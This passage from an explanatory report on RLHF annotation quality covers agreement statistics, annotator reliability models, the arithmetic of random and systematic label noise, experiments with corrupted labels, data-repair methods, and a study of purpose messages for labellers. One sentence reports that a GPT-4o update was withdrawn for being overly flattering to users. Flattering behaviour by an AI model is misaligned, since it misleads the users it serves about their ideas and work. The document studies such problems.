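| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But each of them calls 93 per cent of answers safe, so they would agree on most answers even if neither read anything. If they handed out labels blindly at those rates, they would agree on "safe" 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5 per cent of the time and on "harmful" 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent in total. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

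kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.23 is weak. It is this low because, as the table shows, both annotators flagged only two of the 12 answers that either of them flagged.

This problem is smaller when annotators choose between two answers shown in shuffled order. Each answer comes first about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50 per cent, and 90 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore matters most for harm flags and other rare labels. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots' answers harm disabled people, annotators agreed on about 73 per cent of 525 cases, but kappa averaged 0.31.

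A manager can't tell from a low kappa why annotators disagree. The *DisaBench* annotators gave their highest ratings to the kinds of harm that matched their own experience of disability, which looks more like knowledge than carelessness. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators agreed with one another on 59 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40, but their choices matched their own ratings of the same answers only 60 per cent of the time. Some of that mismatch arises because two equal ratings count as no preference. Even so, much of the apparent conflict between people may come from the format of the question.

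A high kappa can be misleading too. Two annotators who both always pick the longer answer have a kappa of 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that AI models tended to agree with each other more than people did, so a programme's kappa could rise because its annotators start using chatbots.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate annotators' error rates without gold questions. It starts by treating the majority's choice on each item as provisionally correct. It then calculates how often each annotator disagrees with those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

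The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose that, by the method's estimates, one annotator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time. The first picks A and the others pick B. Her choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, while each of theirs gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for B. The combined odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 for A, so A is probably the better answer.

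The full Dawid–Skene model estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each true label, which helps against certain shortcuts, such as marking everything "safe". An annotator who does this is right about every safe answer and wrong about every harmful one, so her labels carry no information and the model gives them effectively no weight.

A statistical model that estimates annotators' reliability from how often they agree needs several labels per item, but most preference pairs have only one or a few. It also assumes that each item has one right answer and that annotators err independently. If six annotators out of ten always pick the longer answer, the model will tend to treat the longer answer as correct and rate the four who read the answers as less reliable. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, objects more generally that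 such models mistake differences of opinion for error.

### Carelessness or no preference?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same survey question months apart gave close to random answers on several issues. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, and that developers then train models on preferences that nobody holds.

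Some of the researchers' evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

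This sorting can't show whether the annotators were careless. The researchers decided that a person had no preference largely because the content, such as a greeting, gave no reason to have one. Someone who moved the slider without reading would produce the same scores of 10, 50 and 100. PRISM's annotators also often rated replies from several models together, so a greeting may have received different scores depending on the other replies.

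A comparison within the other data set, PluriHarms, is more informative. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 annotators of how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Only 5 per cent of annotators rated two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart, but 24 per cent did so for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One of them rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

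If careless annotators put the slider anywhere with equal probability, their two ratings will differ by more than 30 points about half the time. Random rating by a tenth of the annotators would therefore explain the Goldman Sachs result, but about half would have to rate randomly to explain the reactor result. These were largely the same people, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain both results. Many probably didn't know enough about reactors to have a stable view. They may also have skimmed technical prompts more than simple ones. A single researcher had judged the two reactor requests equivalent, and an expert might see a real difference between them.

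To identify inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a group with how much they varied within random selections of that person's ratings. According to the paper's main text, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points.

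The effects appear smaller in the appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 per cent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The headline figure seems to add these two results together, but a developer who filters out the less consistent half would see only the 11 per cent change. The two halves' average ratings differ by 13.2 points, so this filtering would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

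Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings (r = −0.65), so their labels would make a model more permissive instead of cancelling out. But "inconsistent" is a questionable name for what the researchers measured. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in harm, and a careful annotator who rates them accordingly will look less consistent than one who rates every privacy prompt 90. Strict annotators who rate most serious prompts close to 100 also have little room to vary, which could produce part of the correlation.

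The most useful clue for someone running an annotation programme is which items an annotator contradicts herself on. If they are mostly technical or trivial, she probably has no view on them, and a "can't judge" button or a better-qualified annotator would help. If she contradicts herself just as often on easy items, she probably isn't reading them. Telling her how the labels shape a model might make her read more carefully, but it won't give her an opinion on a trivial item such as a greeting.

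### When one answer takes more work

Annotators sometimes take shortcuts because one answer takes more work than another. Beck and colleagues tested this in their study of emissions figures. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

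Participants who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more real errors. Beck and colleagues call this a weak tendency to save work by under-reporting errors. These participants were no less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

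The extra work changed the kind of error people made. They more often wrongly accepted whatever the AI had supposedly suggested, a shortcut that accuracy alone would not have revealed. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

The study used a factual task with right answers, but preference labelling can also give annotators an incentive to avoid the option that takes more work. If an annotator has to write a justification only when she marks an answer as harmful, she will probably mark fewer answers as harmful. Asking for a short reason whichever option she picks would remove the incentive. Asking for no reasons would too, but reasons help reviewers spot other problems.

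### Labels made with AI tools

In September 2026 Cox reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their contracts for using AI to do the work. One said that this happens "all the time" and is the surest way to be removed. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have published figures, so outsiders can't tell how common it is. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of these, 44 per cent had noticed AI use in free-text answers they had collected from online workers, though this figure doesn't show what share of the answers involved AI.

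Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Under an internal guide, they are to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and they may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues also relied mostly on writing style and speed.

Most of these clues are in the wording, so reviewers need written reasons, such as those Project Lily's annotators give, to find them. But if an annotator copies a chatbot's choice and explains it in her own words, reviewers will probably miss it. An annotator who uses a chatbot only to tidy up her explanation looks more suspicious, even though she chose the label herself.

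### The cost of removing too many people

If most annotators prefer encouraging answers, the few who prefer blunt ones will have the lowest agreement scores. Removing them as unreliable will raise the programme's agreement figures, but it will also remove the labels that would have trained the reward model to score criticism highly.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this kind of filtering removes the wrong people. The researchers needed data that still included known spammers, meaning people whose work had failed the original researchers' quality checks, and only two of the 22 data sets they considered were suitable. One contained safety ratings from 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, and the other was an opinion survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. They scored everyone's reliability with three common methods, including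 average kappa and a relative of Dawid–Skene called MACE, and removed the lowest scorers first.

On the safety ratings, kappa and MACE separated spammers from genuine annotators best when the team removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of annotators. On the survey, no method did better than keeping everyone. Removing more than about 5 per cent moved the average answers of those who remained away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers gave labels that looked like anyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Methods designed to detect random behaviour missed many spammers and flagged sincere dissenters instead.

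Five per cent isn't a universal limit. Neither data set contains choices between two answers, and the analysis counts any spammer whom the original checks missed as genuine. The results are still evidence against removing people for low agreement alone. A sincere dissenter will usually choose the same answer again when the two answers swap places, while a random clicker often won't. If an annotator's choices are consistent but differ from her colleagues', a reviewer should ask for her reasons before removing her.

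Labels can easily miss a small group's views even without a filter. If a tenth of annotators share a minority view and three people judge each pair, 73 per cent of pairs will have no label from anyone in that group. With 15 people per pair, that falls to 21 per cent. In simulations with a fixed share of spam, *NUTMEG* (2025) likewise needed more labels per item to recover the views of smaller groups.

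Some developers have chosen to filter very little. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had not selected annotators by agreement and had banned only a few for very poor work. They hoped that a larger, more varied data set would be worth about as much as a smaller, more strictly checked one.

Filtering can also change how the remaining annotators behave. Munir and colleagues describe data workers in insecure jobs who give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest answer could cost them money. Loosening the filter later won't recover their honest answers, because they never recorded them.

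## How to estimate the damage careless labels do to a model

No check catches every careless annotator, so some careless labels end up training the reward model. The harm depends on how many there are and, more importantly, on whether they favour the same kind of answer. Annotation managers can estimate both effects with simple arithmetic before anyone trains a model. Researchers have also measured the harm directly by corrupting labels on purpose and training models on them.

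### Random clicks weaken a preference

Suppose 80 per cent of careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B, so p = 0.8, and carelessness flips a share e of the labels. A label for A can then arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and her label survived, or she preferred B and her label flipped. Adding these together gives

observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

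Half of random clicks land on the answer the annotator would have chosen anyway, so only the other half flip the label. If annotators click at random for 40 per cent of labels, the flip rate e is 0.2, and A's share falls from 80 per cent to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68 per cent.

The reward model learns the score gap that reproduces the observed share. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39 for odds of 80 to 20 but only 0.75 for 68 to 32. A still scores higher than B, so the main model learns the right preference, but more weakly. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and the penalty weight β is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the theoretically optimal model gives A 82 per cent of the time instead of 94.

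Random clicks also make slight preferences harder to detect, because they multiply each preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. The precision of an estimate grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a preference close to 50 per cent.

| Labels clicked at random | Share flipped (e) | An 80% preference appears as | Learned score gap | Labels needed near an even split |
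|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 20% | 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× |
| 40% | 0.2 | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8× |
| 60% | 0.3 | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3× |
| 80% | 0.4 | 56% | 0.24 | 25× |
| 90% | 0.45 | 53% | 0.12 | 100× |

For slight preferences, 10,000 labels that include 4,000 random clicks provide about as much information as 3,600 careful ones. If the developer could find and delete the random clicks, 6,000 careful labels would remain. Leaving the random clicks in dilutes the careful labels, which has about the same effect as losing 2,400 of them.

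Careless labels weaken strong preferences more than mild ones. When e is 0.2, no answer can appear to win more than 80 per cent of the time, however bad its rival. A judgement that 99 per cent of careful annotators share, such as rejecting dangerous advice, should produce a score gap of 4.60, more than three times the gap for an 80 per cent preference. With 40 per cent random clicks, the gap falls to 1.35, less than twice the gap the weaker preference produces under the same conditions, so the reward model becomes worse at telling a serious fault from a minor one.

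### Shortcuts can reverse a preference

The formula for flipped labels assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A more general version covers any kind of carelessness. If a share s of labels comes from a shortcut that picks A a fraction q of the time, then

observed share for A = (1 − s)p + sq

Suppose careful annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 60 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of labels are careless. If the careless labels are random clicks, half of them go to the shorter answer, which still wins with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56 per cent of all labels. If the careless labels always go to the longer answer, the shorter answer loses with 36 per cent. Less extreme shortcuts can also change the winner. If the careless annotators copy a chatbot that picks the shorter answer 30 per cent of the time, the shorter answer gets 48 per cent.

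Random clicks can't reverse a preference on average, even if they make up 99 per cent of the labels, but a consistent shortcut can do so with far fewer. If 60 per cent of careful labels favour the shorter answer, it loses its majority once more than a sixth of all labels automatically go to the longer one. Collecting more labels with the same shortcut only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result.

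Training the main model then amplifies the reversed preference. Suppose the main model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, the two answers in each labelled pair differ by 100 words, and the reward model's score changes linearly with length. In theory, optimal training then shifts the average length by the score change per word times the variance of the lengths, divided by β. With β = 0.5, the results are as follows.

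| The other 40% of labels | Shorter answer wins | Score advantage of the shorter answer | Average length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, like the rest | 60% | 0.41 | 219 words |
| Random clicks | 56% | 0.24 | 252 words |
| Always the longer answer | 36% | −0.58 | 415 words |

The careful annotators wanted shorter answers, but the model's answers are now more than a third longer than before. If the developer collects new labels on these answers and the shortcut persists, another round of training will add roughly 115 more words. Real training differs from this optimum, and real reward models respond to much more than length, but training still reinforces whatever raises the score, including features that raise it by mistake. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that this stage amplifies label errors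 instead of suppressing them.

Like careless annotators, users can introduce this kind of bias. OpenAI has said that users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, may have contributed to the overly flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

An early experiment on language models fits the arithmetic for random error well. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) needed to know the right label for every pair of answers, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They flipped some of the reward model's labels, then used the altered set to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts or hold a conversation. They measured the smaller model's win rate, the share of prompts on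 which the reward model scored the answer it gave after this training above the one it gave before.

When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The calculated number of labels needed also rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Training still improved the model even with 45 per cent of labels wrong, but completely random labels made it slightly worse.

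These error rates count flipped labels, so if carelessness meant only random clicks, the curve would steepen when annotators clicked at random for about 80 per cent of labels. The people running the programme would have noticed by then. The experiment is therefore fairly reassuring about random clicking, at least for small models.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error and found that, when equally frequent, they did similar harm. But none of the three favoured a particular kind of answer. In one, every label was equally likely to flip, and in the other two, errors were more common when the answers were close in quality. The result is therefore less reassuring about shortcuts, because it doesn't show that an annotator who always picks the longer answer does as little harm as one who clicks at random.

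Errors that depend on the content of the answers can do more damage. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, chose which labels to flip with a formula based on features such as the length of the two answers, so the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on two public data sets with direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often the trained model ranked uncorrupted test pairs correctly, and its win rate against the starting model, as judged by an AI.

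| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: pairs ranked correctly | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: pairs ranked correctly | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, flipping a tenth of the labels barely changed the model's accuracy at ranking pairs, but it cut the win rate from 87 to 34 per cent. The judge now preferred the model from before this training. A developer who looked only at ranking accuracy would have missed most of the harm. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate recovered at high error rates while ranking accuracy fell almost to chance.

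The collapse on HH_Golden is much worse than anything Gao and colleagues saw at 10 per cent, but the pattern of errors may not be the only reason. HH_Golden's preferred and rejected answers come from clearly different sources, which Xu and colleagues think makes a model more likely to overfit. The two experiments also used different models and judges. These errors also hurt larger models. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the ranking accuracy of both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B fell by about nine points.

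Two studies of training on questions with checkable answers reach different conclusions about how much error a model can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), performance in most settings stayed close to normal when up to 30 per cent of the training answers were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of error and measurable losses at 20 to 30 per cent. The conclusions depend partly on what counts as a small loss, and neither study used preference labels.

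Both papers also describe damage that a developer could easily overlook. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* used the model's own most common mistake as the wrong answer. One Llama model's training scores on mathematics looked almost the same however many answers were wrong, because the model was learning the wrong answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, training on wrong answers shortened the model's reasoning, although no label specified its length.

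### Shortcuts that real annotators take

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied shortcuts that annotators took on their own, rather than errors that researchers chose and added to the labels. They paid 73 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to write hard multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225. They recorded signs of low effort, such as how quickly people worked, how much they typed, whether they copied from the passage and whether they put the correct option first. They then averaged each sign over each person's questions.

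These signs seem to reflect how people think. Annotators who took more shortcuts tended to do worse on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Their questions were also easier for models to solve by crude methods, such as answering without seeing the passage.

The shortcuts appeared to affect the models trained on these questions too. Malaviya and colleagues trained one model on questions from the third of annotators who took the most shortcuts, and others on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators. When they measured shortcut-taking by all the signs combined, the first model answered 83.4 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, and the others averaged 86.9 per cent. When they used each sign separately, the first model did worse for five of the six. The exception was reusing the same words from question to question.

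Part of that gap may come from the test rather than the training. The model trained on shortcut-prone annotators was tested on questions written by more careful annotators, which were probably harder, while the other models were tested on a mixture. Annotators' habits also have more room to show when they write questions than when they choose between two answers. The study is good evidence that shortcuts leave patterns in the data, but weaker evidence of how much they harm a model. For preference labels, the effect could be smaller because each label contains so little information, or larger because thousands of labels can reflect the same shortcut.

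### How much error public data sets contain

Estimates of label error vary widely between public data sets. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that trains a classifier on the labels and flags those that conflict with its predictions. It flagged 38.97 per cent of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and 3.58 per cent of HelpSteer, a collection of ratings from Nvidia. It also flagged 47.77 per cent of SHP, which is based on votes by Reddit users.

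These figures don't mean that Anthropic's annotators were ten times as careless as Nvidia's. HelpSteer's annotators scored each answer, while HH-RLHF's chose between two answers. The tool checked 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the data set, so it apparently judged each answer separately. If an annotator correctly chooses the better of two good answers, the other is labeled "rejected". A classifier that sees only the rejected answer may well predict that it is good and flag the label, even though the comparison was right.

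*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF still scored the answer annotators had rejected higher in 26 per cent of pairs. The paper also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers. Its choice matched the annotators' in 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model had ranked as they did both before and after this training, but in 34 per cent of the pairs that it had ranked the other way both times.

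A label that two models contradict is worth rechecking, but the models may share a bias. Revel and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between models and labels to ambiguous pairs. Some disagreement would remain even if every annotator were careful and the reward model were perfect. If 73 per cent of people prefer A, a perfect reward model ranks A higher and contradicts the other 27 per cent, who made no mistake.

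Comparing annotators with experts has a similar problem, because their disagreements may reflect differences in expertise or taste as much as carelessness. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19 to 37 per cent of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark are wrong, but "wrong" can mean that an expert disagreed.

A low share of flagged labels can also be misleading. If every annotator always picked the longer answer, a classifier could predict the labels almost perfectly and would flag hardly any of them. The share mainly measures how unpredictable the labels are, and the most damaging kind of carelessness makes them easier to predict.

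### The case for repairing the data instead

A developer might reasonably ask why annotators need to know or care about the model if software can repair their mistakes. Repair needs no cooperation from annotators and reveals nothing about the product. It works on labels bought years ago, and the developer can test it before paying for it. It also avoids the risk that annotators who understand their influence will misuse that influence.

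The simplest repair is to have several annotators label each pair. Suppose a pair has a clear right answer and each label is wrong 20 per cent of the time, as happens when 40 per cent of labels are random clicks. A majority vote of three annotators is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 6 per cent of the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a relative of the Dawid–Skene method to give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Under the paper's formula, a pair with maximum disagreement still gets half the full weight, so a three-to-two vote has less influence but is not discarded.

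Noise-tolerant training needs only one label per pair. It replaces p, the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer, with e + (1 − 2e)p, where e is the share of labels assumed to be flipped. If an annotator chooses an answer to which the model gave a 5 per cent chance, ordinary training pulls the scores towards that choice with a strength of 0.95. If the developer assumes that 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the strength drops to 0.12, because the annotator is more likely to have made a mistake than to have corrected the model.

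Xu and colleagues estimate e separately for each pair, from features such as length, and alternate between updating these estimates and training the model. With 40 per cent of HH_Golden labels flipped, their method raised the share of test pairs that Pythia-1B ranked correctly from 59 to 99 per cent, and its win rate from 27 to 79 per cent. With the same share of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 65 to 79 per cent on ranking and from 56 to 69 per cent on win rate.

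Data cleaning removes suspect labels instead. The method that Pan and colleagues propose, SelectiveRM, works on answers that annotators have labelled good or bad one at a time:

1. Convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. Have the current reward model predict a label for every answer.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each recorded label to each prediction. The cost is the distance between the two texts plus the mismatch between the label and the prediction.
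4. Find the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the labels, and leave the rest out. The share is one minus the estimated error rate.
5. Update the reward model on the matched labels, then return to step 2.

In a simple example, ten annotators each label one of ten nearly identical answers, all full of empty compliments. The eight careful annotators label theirs "bad" and the two careless ones label theirs "good", so the reward model learns to predict a 20 per cent chance of "good". The distances between the texts are close to zero, so only the mismatches between labels and predictions matter. On the usual logarithmic measure, the mismatch is −ln(0.8) = 0.22 for a "bad" label and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 for a "good" one. If the method matches 80 per cent of labels, it leaves out the two careless ones, and the reward model trains on the eight correct labels.

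Pan and colleagues tested the method by flipping 20 per cent of the labels in three data sets. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the reward model's average squared error by 11 to 36 per cent. When they used these reward models to train two main models, the share of safe replies to hostile prompts rose by one to five percentage points. Better reward models therefore improved the main models, but by much less than the drop in error might suggest.

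Correcting for label errors doesn't always work, even when researchers introduced the errors themselves. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs with a clear difference in quality. This helped when errors were concentrated in pairs of similar quality, but not when every label was equally likely to flip. It also relied on the large reward model that had defined the right answers, which a real developer wouldn't have. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, every improved algorithm trained on data that was half wrong stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data.

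### Errors that repair cannot see

The ten flattering answers also show how cleaning can go wrong. Suppose this time seven annotators label them good because the answers are long, and only the three who read them label them bad. The reward model now predicts a 70 per cent chance of "good", so the loss is 0.36 for a "good" label and 1.20 for a "bad" one. If the method leaves out the 30 per cent of labels with the highest loss, it removes the three careful ones, and the reward model then predicts a higher chance of "good" for empty compliments than before.

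Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors look like a genuine pattern. They describe this as an adversarial scenario, but it also happens when tired annotators independently discover the same shortcut.

The version of noise-tolerant training that Xu and colleagues tested has a related weakness. It estimates e from the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not from which one is longer. In the earlier example, careful annotators chose the longer answer 40 per cent of the time, and the shortcut raised this to 64 per cent. Flipping labels in both directions at a rate e would give 0.4 + 0.2e, which can't exceed 60 per cent. If the pairs are otherwise alike, no value of e can explain the labels, so training will treat at least part of the shortcut as a real preference for longer answers.

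Voting also corrects far fewer errors when annotators share a shortcut. Suppose the shorter answer is clearly better, but 40 per cent of annotators always pick the longer one. A majority vote of five is then wrong 32 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if those annotators clicked at random. Once more than half of annotators take the shortcut, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

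Developers who know about a systematic error can often undo it. Suppose 40 per cent of labels automatically go to the longer answer, and the shorter answer gets 36 per cent of all labels. That 36 per cent must come from the remaining 60 per cent of labels, so the true preference for the shorter answer is 0.36/0.60, or 60 per cent. But developers can rarely tell from the labels alone which shortcut annotators took or how often. They can find out by having a sample carefully relabelled, or from annotators who are willing to admit how they work.

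Repairs of this kind can't fix an honest misjudgement that most annotators share. The repaired data are a better record of what annotators would click when paying attention, which isn't necessarily what helps the user.

Using cheap software to repair labels makes good sense for random errors, but much less for errors that annotators share. Making annotators more aware therefore has to compete with that software if it only reduces random clicking. It could be worth much more if it stops annotators from taking the same shortcut.

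### An estimate for a real programme

Gold questions can also show how common carelessness is across a programme. Suppose careful annotators get 95 per cent of them right, and the whole workforce gets 77 per cent. If the rest click at random between two options, their share c satisfies 0.95(1 − c) + 0.5c = 0.77, so c is 40 per cent.

The manager can't tell from the overall score whether the careless labels favour one kind of answer. If the shorter answer is right in half of the gold questions, people who always pick the longer one also average 50 per cent, and the workforce still scores 77. The manager can see the difference by scoring the questions where the longer answer is right separately from those where the shorter one is.

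| The careless 40% | Score when the shorter answer is right | Score when the longer answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Click at random | 77% | 77% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 57% | 97% |

The same split works for other features, such as compliments or bullet points, as long as the manager thinks to check them. Few annotators answer enough gold questions for this on their own, but a whole workforce does. With 1,000 responses to each type of question, a score of 77 per cent has a margin of error of about three points. Where the right answer depends on taste, the manager can have trusted annotators relabel a few hundred ordinary pairs and compare how often each feature wins in the old and new labels.

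If the scores show no lean, the manager can estimate the cost of carelessness. When preferences are slight, a label from a batch with a share c of random clicks carries as much information as (1 − c)² careful labels. Reducing random clicks from 40 to 30 per cent raises this figure from 0.36 to 0.49, so the same number of labels carries 36 per cent more information. On a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, buying enough extra labels to get the same improvement would cost about $1,800. Training or information for annotators that achieves this reduction is worth paying for if it costs less than $1,800.

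If the scores show a bias, no number of extra labels would correct it. To estimate the damage, the manager can ask the developer to train two small reward models, one on ordinary labels and one on the same number of labels from trusted annotators, and test both on pairs that trusted annotators have judged separately. Both models should train on the same pairs, because otherwise the one trained on easier pairs may look better even if its labels were no more careful.

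## How to raise effort: a sense of purpose, set beside pay and clear rules

Telling annotators what their work is for takes little time or money, so it would be worthwhile even if it helped only a little. Several experiments have tested messages about purpose, but none used preference labels. People who believe their work is useful tend to do more of it. Developers with careless annotators need more accurate work, and there is much less evidence that a belief in the work's usefulness improves accuracy.

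### Labelling tumour cells

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) describes the experiment closest to ordinary annotation. The researchers hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Before labelling, each had to watch a three-minute video and pass a short quiz, both unpaid. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop after any image.

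The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three versions of the job. In the first, the video thanked the workers, explained that medical researchers had more images than they could label, and described the cells as cancerous. The second gave no purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". The third also gave no purpose, and warned workers that nobody would keep their labels. The pay and the task were the same in all three.

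| | Labels discarded | No purpose given | Medical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers assigned | 828 | 798 | 845 |
| Labelled at least one image | 72.3% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
| Labelled five or more images | 34.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Average number of images, among those who labelled any | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 61.4% | 65.1% | 67.6% |

Telling people about the medical purpose raised participation by 4.6 percentage points after adjusting for country, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also kept people labelling for longer. Among those who labelled at least one image, 57 per cent of people told the medical purpose reached five, compared with 49 per cent of people told no purpose. With both effects combined, the average person assigned to the medical version labelled 5.7 images, compared with 4.7 for those told no purpose, an increase of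 23 per cent.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Chandler and Kapelner's analysis of all 12,724 labelled images estimates the gain from the medical purpose at 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so they report no significant change. The table shows a larger gap of 2.5 points because it weights every worker equally, whereas the analysis weights every image equally and so gives more weight to people who labelled a lot. Accuracy was 14 points lower among workers who had labelled more than ten images. By the table's figures, the 2.5-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so the typical worker probably took slightly more care when she knew the purpose. But developers train on the labels, and across all of them any gain was too small to detect.

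People who left before labelling any images have no accuracy score, which could bias these comparisons. Some people stayed only because of the medical purpose, and if they were less careful than the rest, their lower accuracy would have hidden part of any improvement.

Telling people that their labels would be thrown away had a much clearer effect. It lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, although those who stayed labeled about as many images. These workers also knew that nobody would check their labels, which Chandler and Kapelner offer as an explanation for the drop, so the result doesn't show that pointlessness alone makes people careless. Asked afterwards how meaningful the task was, these workers rated it 3.44 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.54 from workers who had been told no purpose. Those who had been told the medical purpose rated it 4.37.

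An annotator who suspects that her labels make no difference among thousands of others is in a similar position to the workers whose labels were discarded. A manager who can't name the client can still tell her that someone checks a sample of her labels and that the rest are used for training, if both are true.

The gain in quantity may be worth less to an annotation programme than it looks. Workers in the experiment chose how much to do, while many annotators work to a quota or for fixed hours. Where annotators can choose, a purpose message saves the cost of finding more people, but the developer still pays for each extra label. Helping cancer researchers is also an unusually attractive purpose, and making a chatbot's tone less flattering may motivate people less. Chandler and Kapelner don't expect their results to carry over easily to long-term jobs.

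### Purpose compared with pay

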